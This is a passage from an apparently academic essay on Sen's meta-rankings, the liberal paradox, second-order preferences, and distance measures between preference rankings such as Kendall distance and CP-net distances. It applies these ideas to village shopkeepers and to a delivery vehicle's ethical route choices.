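In "Liberty, Unanimity and Rights" (1976), Sen kept the rights and weakened the Pareto principle. He distinguished between having a preference and wanting it to count in a group's decision. Lewd could say that he would love to see Prude read the book, but that what Prude reads is none of his business.

Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, explain that this solution relies on a "liberal individual", who asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with what other people want in their own protected spheres. Suppose Lewd is such a person. He prefers a to b, b to c, and a to c. Prude's protected preference is c over a, so Lewd withdraws a over c. His other two preferences still form a cycle with Prude's protected preference, so he must withdraw one of them too. He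 keeps b over c, because it concerns his own reading, and withdraws a over b.

Sen's modified Pareto principle applies only to preferences that everyone wants counted. Lewd no longer wants his preference for a over b counted, so the third step of the paradox fails. The social ranking is now b, c, a, and Lewd reads the book. If Prude is the liberal individual, he withdraws his preference for a over b for the same reason, with the same result. One liberal individual is enough to avoid the paradox in a group of any size.

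The rights themselves must not conflict, though, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out in 1974 that they can. Suppose one neighbour wants her walls to match the other's, the other wants hers to be different, and each is decisive between options that differ only in her own walls. If both have white walls, the second neighbour prefers pink for hers. The first then prefers pink too, the second then prefers white, and so does the first, which brings them back to white walls. The social ranking is circular even without the Pareto principle, so asking someone to withdraw a preference about another person's walls does not help.

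In the designers' vote about the delivery vehicle, a moral rule could remove an option from every resident's ballot. A liberal individual removes a comparison, and only from his own ballot. He also keeps his tastes. Lewd doesn't have to wish that he found Prude's discomfort less amusing. His second-order preference is only about what the group should do with his ranking, so it is less demanding than the wish to be a different kind of person.

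Under this solution, both men would still be happier if Prude read the book. Critics have asked why the two shouldn't sign a contract in which Prude promises to read it and Lewd promises not to. But Prude would gain by leaving the book closed, and Lewd by finding another copy, so someone would have to watch them both at home to enforce the contract. A person who thinks Prude's reading is none of his business also wouldn't want to offer him the contract.

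Another worry is that Lewd's freedom may depend on somebody's goodwill. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this kind of freedom is formally close to Sen's minimal liberalism and faces a version of the same paradox. It adds that republicans can't easily escape the paradox in the usual way, by restricting which preferences people may have. This makes sense, because freedom isn't secure if it lasts only while the neighbours have tolerant preferences. Sen's solution is open to a similar complaint, since it applies only if at least one of the two men is liberal. If neither is, the group has to decide whether to override Lewd's right or the shared preference.

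### Whether Sen's condition describes a right

Most of Sen's critics accepted the proof but objected to his definition of liberalism. Hillinger and Lapham, for example, made this objection in 1971. Sen replied that they had not questioned the theorem, and that he had been afraid of disputes about definitions when he wrote the paper. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces the argument from this exchange to a second debate in 1996.

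The economist M. J. Farrell raised one objection in 1976. If two states of society differ only in a matter private to one person, he wrote, a liberal would say that society has no choice to make between them. Society should choose between groups of states, and leave each person to choose within a group. But Farrell admitted that people would have to argue politically about where to draw the lines between groups, with some wanting to leave much to individuals and others very little.

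A second objection, which builds on remarks by Nozick, is that a right is a freedom to act and not a power over the social ranking. On this view, Lewd's right to read means that he may pick up the book. Several economists expressed such rights as game forms, which specify the strategies each person may use and the outcome of each combination. Gotoh and colleagues point out that variants of the paradox reappear in this framework. Sen also replied that somebody still has to decide which strategies to permit. For example, a game form can give a smoker the right to smoke in a public room or a non-smoker the right to stop him, but it doesn't determine which of them should have the right.

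The game-form account seems closer to what people usually mean by a right, since you can exercise a right without anyone knowing your preferences. But it doesn't remove the need for a moral judgement about other people's preferences. Two people who are free to act may still want to interfere with each other, and we can ask whether those wishes should carry any weight.

Saari and Petron (2019) interpret the cycle differently, as identifying cases in which one person's choice causes difficulties for others. One of their remedies lets a person be decisive only if his choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on anyone else. In the book example, Lewd's decision to read moves Prude from his first choice to his last, and Prude's refusal to read does the same to Lewd, so both rights would be in doubt. This restriction is sensible when the harm is noise or smoke, but it is harder to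 accept for reading, because someone could then weaken your right to read a book by hating the thought of your reading it. Sen's liberal individual instead sets aside his meddlesome preference and leaves the other person's right intact.

### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Hirschman

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, like Sen, put preferences on two levels in the 1970s. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) describes an unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. The addict wants the 
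second desire to determine what he does, and Frankfurt called this a second-order volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, without wanting to act on it. He has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition.

Frankfurt used the distinction to explain what a person is. He used the word "wanton" for a creature that acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which desire that is. A person does care, and has free will when he is able to have the will he wants. Morality plays no special part in this account. Someone who wants to be moved by greed is as much a person as someone who wants to be moved by kindness.

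Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" (1974) analyzed second-order preferences using decision theory. In Jeffrey's version of that theory, people rank propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. "I smoke tonight" and "I prefer smoking to not smoking" are both propositions, so both can appear in one ranking. A smoker can rank smoking above abstaining and also rank preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke. These rankings are consistent because the first compares actions and the second compares preferences.

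Jeffrey's smoker therefore needs only one ranking, whose items include statements about his own preferences. Sen's meta-ranking is a separate ordering of complete rankings. A smoker who wishes he didn't like cigarettes has expressed a view about one pair in his ranking, but not about whether a ranking with a second fault would be better or worse than his own.

The economist Albert Hirschman, writing in the 1980s, wanted to explain how people's values change. He argued that metapreferences would be of little interest if they always agreed with what people chose, and easy to dismiss if they never affected it. The best evidence for them is that people sometimes change their behaviour after a struggle with themselves. He distinguished these changes from mere shifts in taste, such as coming to prefer pears to apples, which nobody feels a need to defend. The distinction matters for policy because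 a charge on pollution raises its cost, whereas a law against it also expresses disapproval and may lead polluters to think differently about what they do. Hirschman thought economists who recommended charges had overlooked this second effect.

Political scientists have also used the word "metapreference" for preferences about how a group decides. Grofman and Uhlaner (1985), in *Metapreferences and the Reasons for Stability in Social Choice*, explicitly distinguish this meaning from Jeffrey's and Hirschman's. They wanted to explain why group decisions seldom cycle, although theory predicts that majority preferences often will. Suppose Arrow's three voters, for whom every alternative loses to another by majority vote, have just chosen disarmament. Two of them would prefer hot war and could reopen the matter. They may still leave the decision alone because they value fair procedures, want to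 honour commitments they made during the debate, or think that a group should stand by its decisions. The outcome is then stable even though the majority preferences are still cyclic.

| Writer | Object of the higher preference | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | which desire moves a person to act | to explain what a person is, and free will |
| Jeffrey | statements about one's own preferences | to describe inner conflict in decision theory |
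| Hirschman | one's own tastes and values | to explain deliberate changes in values |
| Sen, 1974 and 1977 | complete rankings of options | to compare rankings morally, among other uses |
| Sen, 1976 | which of one's own comparisons a group counts | to reconcile rights with shared preferences |
| Grofman and Uhlaner | procedures and features of a decision process | to explain why groups accept decisions |

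Of these, only Sen's meta-ranking compares complete rankings. The objections below apply to the other proposals in different degrees.

### Redundancy

One objection is that a person's preferences may already include her moral views, which would leave a second level with nothing to add. The objection depends on a concept of preference that the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman defends. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), he holds that to prefer x to y is to judge x better in terms of everything one considers relevant to the choice.

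His argument starts from economists' assumption that an agent who knows which options are available never chooses one when she prefers another. If her preferences left out something that influenced her choices, such as a moral commitment, they would not determine what she chose. So her preferences must reflect her moral commitments as well as her comfort, loyalties and habits.

Hausman also thinks that Sen misdescribed what economists mean by "preference". Sen said that they mainly use preferring x to mean either being better off with x or choosing x. Hausman rejects the first meaning because a voter can prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result won't affect her interests. He rejects the second because game theory requires people to have preferences among outcomes they can't choose. If your move determines which options I have left, you need to rank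 the results of each choice I could then make.

The woman with a neighbour in hospital acts on Sen's ranking C, which puts an hour's visit first, a whole day's visit second and staying at home last. On Hausman's account, C is her preference ranking. When the hospital is too far away for a short visit, she prefers going for the whole day to staying at home, though she would be happier at home. A and B describe her welfare, M describes what morality recommends, and calling them preferences only causes confusion.

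This is a good argument about words, but the other rankings still exist under different names. The woman still has views about what would be best for her and what would be most moral, and Sen's question of how to order them remains. A total ranking contains only the result of weighing such considerations. Hausman himself says that a complete and transitive ranking of everything would be a remarkable intellectual achievement, that real people don't have one, and that economists usually take preferences as given. He thinks economists could say more about how preferences form, and a person's judgement that she ought to care more about her neighbour surely belongs in that explanation.

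The objection that second-order preferences are redundant is stronger in the case of Jeffrey's smoker, who wishes to be free of a craving. Hausman argues that the objects of preference must be complete states of the world, because whether Jack wants a second scoop of ice cream depends on his dinner, his diet and his suit. A complete state could include the person's own preferences, in which case the smoker's wish is an ordinary preference for one state over another and needs no second ranking. The objection seems right for wishes of this kind.

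It is less convincing for moral judgements. Someone may believe that the other-regarding ranking is morally better than her own and still prefer, all things considered, to stay as she is. Her total ranking shows only that she prefers not to change. To represent her moral belief as well, we need a separate evaluation of rankings by a moral standard alone. That evaluation is a meta-ranking, even if we follow Hausman and don't call it a preference.

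In the liberal paradox, Hausman would include Lewd's respect for Prude in Lewd's total ranking if Lewd considers it relevant. That ranking might then be b, c, a, and the cycle would not arise. Sen would instead record that Lewd prefers a to b and doesn't want this preference counted. Hausman's version is simpler, but it leaves out the fact that Lewd gives up something he would have enjoyed. It also doesn't refute the theorem, which covers every possible combination of rankings, including those of people who have considered everything and still want to control what their neighbours read.

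### Regress

If we need a meta-ranking to judge rankings, we may need something else to judge the meta-ranking. The number of possible orderings grows quickly with each level. Three options have six possible rankings without ties, and those six rankings have 720 possible meta-rankings. The number of ways to order the 720 meta-rankings has 1,747 digits.

Nobody has to work through the higher levels. Sen used them as an optional tool for measuring how strong preferences are, and a person can judge one ranking better than another without having any view about meta-rankings. The more serious problem is explaining where the second level gets its authority. Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about desires is just one more desire. If an addict's craving conflicts with his wish to be rid of it, why should the wish take priority merely because it is about the craving?

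A. C. W. Bethel gave an example in which a second-order desire arguably shouldn't take priority over a first-order one. A man wants a Porsche, and also wants to stop wanting things like Porsches. He might conclude that he ought to get rid of the second desire, because it is spoiling his fun.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He thought that a person can identify decisively with a desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels, so that no further question remains. In 1987 he compared it to checking a sum. You could check forever, but stopping is not arbitrary once you are confident the answer is right. The comparison works only if there is also something to be right about when you decide which desire to identify with. Your confidence in the sum rests on evidence about arithmetic, and it is not clear what the corresponding evidence would be for that decision.

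This objection has less force against Sen's moral meta-ranking, which is meant to get its authority from a moral code rather than from being on a higher level. The meta-ranking applies the code's standard to rankings of options. One can ask what justifies the code, but anyone who ranks options morally faces the same question. The delivery vehicle's designers would have to defend their view that endangering children is worse than delaying ambulances whether they wrote it as a ranking of four options or as a ranking of the 24 possible rankings of those options.

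The regress does limit how much a meta-ranking can help people resolve a moral disagreement. People whose moral codes disagree about the assurance and other-regarding rankings could rank the codes themselves, but they would need a standard for comparing codes, and they may disagree about that as well. To persuade each other, they need reasons for or against cooperating with exploiters, which they could have discussed without a meta-ranking.

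### From a ranking of rankings to an action

Someone may consider M the most moral ranking but act on a different one. Sen's list includes C, the ranking that her choices follow, and C can come anywhere in her meta-ranking. For example, a smoker may put the non-smoker's ranking first and still smoke every evening.

In some cases a second-order preference leads directly to an action. Suppose Jeffrey's smoker ranks four combinations, from best to worst:

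1. He abstains and prefers abstaining.
2. He smokes and prefers smoking.
3. He abstains but prefers smoking.
4. He smokes but prefers abstaining.

Tonight he prefers smoking, and he can't change that before bed. Only the second and third combinations are available, so he smokes. If a clinic later offers a course that removes the craving, the first combination becomes available, and he signs up. His second-order preference gives him a reason to change his tastes when he can, but no reason to act tonight as if he already had.

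Sen wanted more than this, since his committed person acts against her own welfare without waiting for her tastes to improve. The simplest way to connect a meta-ranking with action is to assume that people always act on the ranking they put first. One attempt to axiomatise Sen's meta-rankings places them in a "Kantian-ruled" world to supply such a link. But if everyone who ranked M first also acted on it, C and M would never differ. The meta-ranking would then be no use for describing the people Sen had in mind, who compromise between morality and their other aims.

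A weaker assumption would be that a person acts on the highest ranking she can bring herself to follow. Suppose the woman with a neighbour in hospital can't bring herself to follow M, under which she would visit all day even when an hour is possible. She may still manage C, under which she would visit all day only when a short visit is impossible. Under A, she would stay at home in that case. If her meta-ranking puts C above A, it is better by that meta-ranking for her to follow C, so the order of the rankings below the top now matters. This assumption still depends on facts about what she can bring herself to do, which no ranking contains. It also rules out the person who could do better and doesn't bother. For the delivery vehicle, the link between meta-ranking and action is easy to provide, because its designers can install whichever ranking comes first.

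In the liberal paradox, the group's decision rule links Lewd's second-order preference to the group's choice. Once he withdraws his preference for a over b, the rule no longer counts it. He doesn't have to struggle with himself to stop acting on that preference, which would be much harder than withdrawing it from a vote.

In a 2001 essay on Sen, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looked for the missing motive in group membership. She read commitment as acting on a principle that it makes sense for a group to follow. In her view, people have to settle who is deciding before they can work out what it is rational to do. A shopkeeper who asks "What should I do?" finds that opening for 55 hours is better whatever her neighbour does. If both see themselves as partners and ask "What should we do?", they compare both opening for 40 hours with both opening for 55. They find the shorter week better,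 so each closes early as her part of the plan.

This gives a better account of why a committed person acts than the meta-ranking does. Seeing herself as part of the group already gives her a reason to do her share, so she doesn't have to survey several rankings, pick the most moral one and then find a motive for following it. The account also fits Sen's remark that people often act out of loyalty to a neighbourhood or social class. It helps less when she isn't sure the other shopkeeper thinks the same way. If he still asks what he should do by himself, he will stay open and take her customers, so she needs the same assurance as before.

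Also, not every group principle is a moral one. The two shopkeepers do best as partners by closing early, but as members of the village they would also have to consider the customers who work all day and can only shop in the evening. Anderson's account explains how a person acts once she has identified with a group, but she may belong to several groups whose principles conflict. A meta-ranking could represent a judgement between these principles, for example by placing the ranking that serves the village above the one that serves its shopkeepers.

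## Measuring how far a ranking lies from a moral one

A large meta-ranking is too long to write out. Four options have 24 possible rankings without ties, and ten options have 3,628,800. Loreggia and colleagues therefore proposed choosing one ranking as the moral reference and counting other rankings as more moral the closer they are to it. Designers then need only the reference and a rule for measuring distance.

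The proposal was partly meant to track changes over time. People in a group gradually adjust their preferences as they deal with each other, and measuring each new ranking's distance from a moral one would show whether it is morally better than the last.

### Counting reversed pairs

The simplest measure is the Kendall distance, the number of pairs of options that appear in opposite order in two rankings. For four options it runs from 0 to 6. The ranking given by the delivery vehicle's payoffs is at distance 5 from its moral ranking, since fast is above slow on the ring road in both, but the other five pairs are reversed.

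The table applies the measure to Sen's three rankings for the shopkeepers, with the other-regarding ranking as the reference. As before, the first letter is a shopkeeper's own choice.

| Ranking | Best to worst | Reversed pairs | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding | CC, CD, DC, DD | none | 0 |
| Assurance | CC, DC, DD, CD | CD and DC, CD and DD | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | CD and DC, CD and DD, CC and DC | 3 |

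The distances put the three rankings in the same order as Sen did.

### Distances between conditional preference networks

Counting pairs one by one is impractical when options have many features, and a CP-net may leave some pairs unranked. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, extended the Kendall distance to cover such gaps. Each pair of options adds one of three amounts:

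- 0 if the two CP-nets order the pair in the same way, or both leave it unranked
- 1 if they order it in opposite ways
- p if one orders it and the other leaves it unranked, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1.

Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net orders gives a distance between 0 and 1. If p were below 0.5, the path from "x over y" to "y over x" through "no view" would be shorter than the direct one, so the measure would not be a proper distance.

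The vehicle's moral CP-net orders all six pairs. Its payoff CP-net reverses four of them, agrees on one, and leaves slow driving past the school unranked against fast driving on the ring road. With p = 0.5, the distance is (4 + 0.5)/6 = 0.75.

The exact distance can take a long time to compute. The researchers show that no method can always decide quickly even whether two CP-nets are at distance zero, unless every NP-complete problem can be solved quickly. They therefore offer two approximations computed directly from the preference tables.

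One distance between CP-nets requires an order of the features in which neither CP-net makes a feature depend on a later one. It fills the gaps in each CP-net by giving earlier features priority over later ones, then counts the pairs of options that the two resulting rankings put in opposite order. We can calculate this count from the CP-nets' tables without listing the pairs. Suppose there are m yes-or-no features, and we write both CP-nets' tables with the same parents for each feature. If a feature has k parents and f features after it, and its two tables differ in one line, that difference reverses 2^(f + m − 1 − k) of the 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1) pairs.

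For the vehicle, the road table contributes 2² = 4 reversed pairs, and the speed table's line for the school street contributes 2⁰ = 1. The approximate distance is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. This exceeds 0.75 because filling the gap in the payoff CP-net ranks slow driving past the school above fast driving on the ring road, so that pair counts as a full disagreement instead of half of one.

This way of filling gaps can distort a moral comparison. Suppose twenty features don't depend on each other, so designers can list them in any order. The exact distance is then the same whichever feature's preference is reversed. But the approximation gives more than half the maximum distance if that feature is listed first, and less than a millionth of the maximum if it is listed last. If "stops for pedestrians" is last, a vehicle that prefers not to stop looks almost perfectly moral.

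The researchers tested their approximations on randomly generated CP-nets with two to nine yes-or-no features, using 1,000 for each number of features. With nine features, which give 512 options, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations took 27 milliseconds. The most relevant test for a meta-ranking was identifying which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. The approximation that needs a shared order of features was wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 13% for the one that doesn't. Both did better than two simple measures that compared the tables line by line.

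The paper also reports that the average error was never more than 10%. That figure is less reassuring, because the formula lets overestimates and underestimates cancel out. None of the CP-nets represented anyone's moral code, since the researchers had no real data. In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to estimate distances.

### Deciding when preferences are close enough

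An agent can use these distances to decide when its preferences need correcting. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, favour separate representations of preferences and ethical principles, because different people can then supply them and designers can choose how to combine them. Rossi and Mattei describe a procedure with two thresholds for doing this:

1. Measure the distance between the agent's preference CP-net and the ethical one. If it is within the first threshold, the agent follows its preferences.
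2. Otherwise, go down the agent's preference order until an option is close enough to the ethical ranking to count as a compromise. The second threshold defines "close enough".

Suppose the vehicle's first threshold is 0.5. The distance of 0.75 exceeds this, so the vehicle checks its options in order of payoff. We could measure each option by how many places it falls below the top of the moral ranking. Fast driving past the school is three places down, slow driving past it is two, and fast driving on the ring road is at the top. The vehicle drives slowly past the school if the second threshold is two places, and takes the ring road if it is one.

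The second threshold works like a hard constraint whose strictness can be adjusted. It leaves room for the agent's preferences, but it fits poorly with the claim in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) that principles should override preferences when they conflict. With a threshold of two places, the vehicle still takes the school street, although the moral ranking puts both ring-road options higher.

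The first threshold is riskier, because a ranking can be close to the moral one and still contain a serious error. Suppose a vehicle's ranking matches the moral one except that it prefers fast to slow driving past the school. The distance between the two rankings is 1/6, well within the threshold, so the vehicle follows its preferences without further checks. When the ring road closes, it speeds past the school. Designers could prevent this by dropping the first threshold and checking every choice against the second, though comparing options in a large CP-net may be slow.

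### When every reversed pair counts the same

The Kendall distance would give the same score to a vehicle whose only error was preferring slow to fast driving on the ring road, which is much less serious. Because it counts all reversed pairs equally, it sorts the 24 rankings of the vehicle's options into only seven levels, each containing one to six rankings.

The measure also gives a questionable result for the shopkeepers. A shopkeeper with the self-sacrificing ranking CD, CC, DC, DD would most like to close early while her neighbour stays open and takes her customers. This ranking differs from the other-regarding one only in the order of CC and CD, so its distance is 1. The assurance ranking's distance is 2, so the self-sacrificing ranking is more moral than the assurance ranking by this measure.

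Some people may agree, because a shopkeeper with this ranking always cooperates. Others would object that she would rather be exploited than have both shops close early, which means she wants her neighbour to behave badly. A moral code can adopt either view under Sen's method, but if it puts the other-regarding ranking first, the Kendall distance determines which view it must adopt.

The results are stranger for someone who considers the assurance ranking the most moral, perhaps because cooperating with exploiters encourages them. The prisoner's dilemma ranking is at distance 1 from the assurance ranking, and the other-regarding ranking is at distance 2. A person who values cooperation in return for cooperation would therefore have to judge a shopkeeper who exploits cooperators more moral than one who always cooperates. I can't think of a plausible moral code that implies this.

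The shortcut is restrictive because each reference produces exactly one meta-ranking. With four options, it produces only 24 meta-rankings, whereas the 24 possible rankings can be ordered without ties in about 6 × 10²³ ways.

### Giving pairs different weights

One remedy is to count some reversed pairs more heavily than others. *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) identifies the conditions under which such a weighted count represents how someone judges rankings. The paper calls a ranking of rankings a hyperpreference and derives it from the person's own ranking of options, R₀. In one example, a manager ranks three job candidates, and a colleague who will work with whoever gets the job ranks them differently. Knowing the colleague's ranking isn't enough to tell which of the manager's possible rankings would disappoint the colleague least.

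They propose three axioms:

- *Independence*: a disagreement about a pair of options costs the same whatever else the two rankings agree or disagree about.
- *Disagreement aversion*: if R's disagreements with R₀ are only some of those that R′ has, then R is better than R′.
- *Symmetry*: if R₀ ties two options or leaves them unranked, it makes no difference which of the two another ranking puts higher.

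The main theorem is that a rule for deriving hyperpreferences satisfies all three axioms if and only if it adds up positive weights for each ranking's disagreements with R₀ and places rankings with lower totals higher. Each pair of options has four weights, one for each kind of disagreement: the two rankings put the options in opposite orders, one orders them and the other ties them, one orders them and the other leaves them unranked, or one ties them and the other leaves them unranked. The weights can differ from pair to pair.

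Independence makes it possible to add the weights of disagreements. Two collections that contain the same disagreements must have the same total weight, however the disagreements are spread across rankings. The Kendall distance is the special case in which every reversed pair has a weight of 1. For ten options without ties, designers would have to choose 45 weights, which is far easier than ordering 3,628,800 rankings.

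When the other-regarding ranking is the reference, disagreement aversion alone puts the assurance ranking above the prisoner's dilemma ranking, because the assurance ranking reverses two pairs and the prisoner's dilemma ranking reverses those two and a third. Any set of positive weights on the pairs therefore reproduces Sen's order, so reproducing it gives the Kendall distance no special support. Disagreement aversion doesn't determine where the self-sacrificing ranking belongs, because that ranking reverses CC and CD and neither of the other two does.

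Writing w(x, y) for the weight of a reversed pair, the assurance ranking comes above the self-sacrificing one when

w(CC, CD) > w(CD, DC) + w(CD, DD).

If the assurance ranking is the reference, the other-regarding ranking comes above the prisoner's dilemma ranking when w(CC, DC) is greater than the same sum. Both conditions hold if the two pairs comparing mutual cooperation with one-sided cooperation have weight 3 and all other pairs have weight 1.

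| Ranking | Kendall distance from other-regarding | Weighted distance from other-regarding | Kendall distance from assurance | Weighted distance from assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Assurance | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-sacrificing | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

With these weights, people who disagree about the best ranking can use the same measure and each get a reasonable order. But the axioms give no reason to choose a weight of 3 over 1, so the designers still have to judge which disagreements matter most, though they can do so pair by pair.

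Independence also rules out some reasonable moral views. A vehicle that prefers driving fast past the school to driving slowly does little harm if it prefers the ring road, because it takes the school street only when the ring road is closed. If it prefers the school street, the same error leads it to speed past the school every day. Someone who judges rankings by the harm they cause would count the error more heavily in the second case, but independence requires it to count equally in both.

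### Counting different choices

Another measure of distance, defined in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences* (Baldiga and Green, 2010), is the probability that two rankings lead to different choices from a random set of available options. If every set contains exactly two options and all pairs are equally likely, this is the Kendall distance divided by the number of pairs. If every option is always available, the distance depends only on which option each ranking places first.

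Four options form 11 sets of two or more. Suppose each set is equally likely to be available. The other-regarding and assurance rankings have different top options in three sets: {CD, DC}, {CD, DD} and {CD, DC, DD}. The other-regarding and self-sacrificing rankings have different top options in the four sets that contain both CC and CD. The distances from the other-regarding ranking are therefore 3/11 for assurance, 4/11 for self-sacrificing and 7/11 for the prisoner's dilemma. This puts the assurance ranking above the self-sacrificing one without weighting particular pairs.

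However, the result depends on choices that the shopkeepers never face. Each controls only her own hours, so she chooses between CC and DC if her neighbour closes early and between CD and DD if he stays open, but never between CC and CD. If we count only the choices she could face, the distance between the other-regarding and self-sacrificing rankings is zero, because both always lead her to close early. Assurance is then less moral than self-sacrifice again, unless the neighbour is certain to cooperate. Baldiga and Green note that their measure may fail to separate different rankings when some sets of options never arise. Treating such rankings as equivalent is reasonable if only conduct matters, but Sen's moral judgements also concern what a person would like to happen.

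Differences near the top of a ranking usually affect more choices than differences near the bottom. Of the vehicle's two single-pair errors, the harmless one therefore gets the larger distance. If all 11 sets are equally likely, preferring slow to fast driving on the ring road changes the choice from four sets, a distance of 4/11. Preferring fast to slow driving past the school is dangerous but changes the choice from only one set, a distance of 1/11.

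Designers could correct this by measuring how much worse each choice is, not just whether it differs. The uneven moral scores from the weighted sum were 3 for driving fast on the ring road, 2.9 for driving slowly there, 2.5 for driving slowly past the school, and 0 for driving fast past it. The harmless error loses 0.1 in each of four sets, or 0.4 in total, and the dangerous error loses 2.5 in one. This measure also allows for the interaction that independence rules out. In a vehicle that prefers the school street, the dangerous error affects every set that includes both speeds past the school, so it adds a loss of 10. But the method requires moral scores, which a ranking alone doesn't provide.

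### Choosing the reference

All these measures start from one ideal ranking, but people may disagree about which ranking that is. Baldiga and Green use their distance to choose the ranking for a group that would agree most often with a randomly selected person about the best available option. In one of their examples, 49% of people rank three options a, b, c, while 48% rank them c, b, a, and 3% rank them b, c, a. If only two options are ever available, the method selects b, c, a, which only 3% of people hold. If all sets of two or more options are equally likely to be available, it selects a, b, c. A group that chose its moral reference this way would therefore first need to decide how to measure distance.

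Loreggia and colleagues suggest treating moral learning as gradually removing uncertainty about what is moral, with a probability for each possible ordering. We could then judge a ranking by its expected distance from the ideal one. Suppose the other-regarding ranking is ideal with probability 0.6 and the assurance ranking with probability 0.4. The expected Kendall distances are 0.8 for the other-regarding ranking, 1.2 for assurance, 1.8 for self-sacrificing and 2.2 for the prisoner's dilemma. The assurance ranking has a smaller expected distance than the self-sacrificing one whenever the probability that the other-regarding ranking is ideal is below 0.75. Moral uncertainty can therefore remove the problem even if every reversed pair counts the same.

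Sen's account doesn't require a reference ranking. A meta-ranking can have several rankings at the top, or leave some uncompared. Distances from a single reference are numbers, so they compare every ranking with every other. Someone who can't decide whether self-sacrifice is better or worse than reciprocity will still get an answer from the distances, and might mistake it for a moral judgement.

In the hyperpreferences of Nana Noumi and colleagues, disagreement aversion implies that each person considers her own ranking the best, since it has no disagreements with itself. Sen, by contrast, introduced meta-rankings partly for people who don't think this, such as a smoker who would rather have a non-smoker's tastes. Designers can still use the theorem by taking R₀ to be the moral ranking instead of the agent's own, as Loreggia and colleagues do with their reference, but the theorem doesn't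 determine which ranking is moral.

In his holiday example, Sen started with a person's own judgment of which of two rankings was closer to hers, and inferred from it which difference mattered more to her. The Kendall distance would make the two rankings equally close, because each reverses one pair. To help choose weights, designers could ask people similar questions about moral rankings, such as whether it is worse for a vehicle to prefer driving slowly on the ring road or to prefer speeding past the school.

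## Checking a moral ranking against people's judgements and reasons

Measuring an agent's distance from a moral ranking is useful only if the designers start from the right ranking. If they want the ranking to match people's moral views, they need evidence of those views. Choices are the easiest evidence to collect, but people can make the same choice for moral or selfish reasons.

### What choices leave open

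Suppose we watch one of the village shopkeepers for two years. Her neighbour opens for 40 hours a week in the first year and 55 in the second. Each of Sen's three rankings leads to a different pair of choices, so two years are enough to tell them apart. But if the neighbour always opened for 55 hours, we couldn't tell a shopkeeper who would have cooperated if he had opened for 40 from one who would have exploited him.

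Even from the full record, we can identify only the ranking she acts on. She may open for 40 hours because she thinks it is right, or because she hopes a good reputation will bring in customers later. Minnameier (2025), in *The Economics of Morality and The Fabric of Social Sciences*, gives the example of someone who prefers a small car when she could afford a larger one. She may be thrifty or worried about the environment, and we can't tell which from her purchase.

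Sometimes a group's behaviour shows something that we can't learn from any one member's. Minnameier describes a 1999 experiment by Batson and colleagues in which participants divided a pleasant and an unpleasant task between themselves and another person. Most chose to toss a coin, in private, and 90% of those who tossed it reported winning. With a fair coin, about 50 in every 100 should have lost, but only 10 reported losing. About 40 must have ignored or misreported the result, though we can't tell which of the 90 reported winners they were.

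### Inferring a moral ranking from agreement

Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, also uses evidence about groups. He starts from the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference. Under this theory, if a person chooses x over y, we can infer that she doesn't prefer y, assuming that one ranking lies behind all her choices. Silva-Leander instead gives each person two rankings, a self-centred one that can include sympathy and a reasoned one that he calls a meta-preference. His meta-preferences rank options, so they are closer to Harsanyi's moral preferences than to Sen's rankings of rankings.

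He separates the two with these assumptions:

- Self-centred rankings differ between at least some people, while everyone in a group has the same reasoned ranking.
- Someone who chooses x over y prefers x by at least one of her rankings and doesn't prefer y by either.
- Without further information, one person's choice is as likely to reflect self-interest as reason.
- The probability of a self-centred motive is the same for everyone, and each person's self-centred motives are independent of other people's.

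Suppose ten people who share a reasoned ranking all choose x over y. If that ranking doesn't favour x, all ten must have had self-centred motives. If each independently has a 60% chance of such a motive, the chance that all ten do is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the reasoned ranking almost certainly favours x. One person's choice would not be enough to conclude this, because the chance of a self-centred motive would be 60%.

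Silva-Leander concludes that wider agreement deserves more moral weight. In his view, an international consensus on human rights counts for more than the norms of a small tribe, whose members may simply have similar interests. He also thinks a budget passed by an elected parliament is a better guide to the importance of goods than market prices are, because shoppers never have to agree with each other. He accepts that his rule would give a decision in India more weight than one in almost any other country. He offers a narrower rule for anyone who finds this uncomfortable, which compares a group only with its own subgroups.

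His second assumption excludes the people Sen was most interested in. The woman with a neighbour in hospital spends the whole day there although she would be happier at home, so her self-centred ranking puts the option she rejects first. Silva-Leander illustrates the assumption with a person who chooses both options when her rankings conflict, but the woman can't both go to the hospital and stay at home. The argument about the ten people depends only on the first half of the assumption, that someone who chooses x prefers it by at least one ranking, so Silva-Leander could drop the second half to include her.

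The assumption that self-centred motives are independent is harder to give up. If 10,000 motorists vote to abolish the speed limit outside a school, they probably all want shorter journeys, so their number is little evidence about what is moral. The children who would be in danger have no vote. It is also a strong assumption that people would share a ranking after reasoning about it, since people who have thought carefully about whether to cooperate with exploiters still disagree. The method works best when people with very different interests agree, but they disagree on many of the questions that a moral ranking has to cover.

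### Asking people about queues

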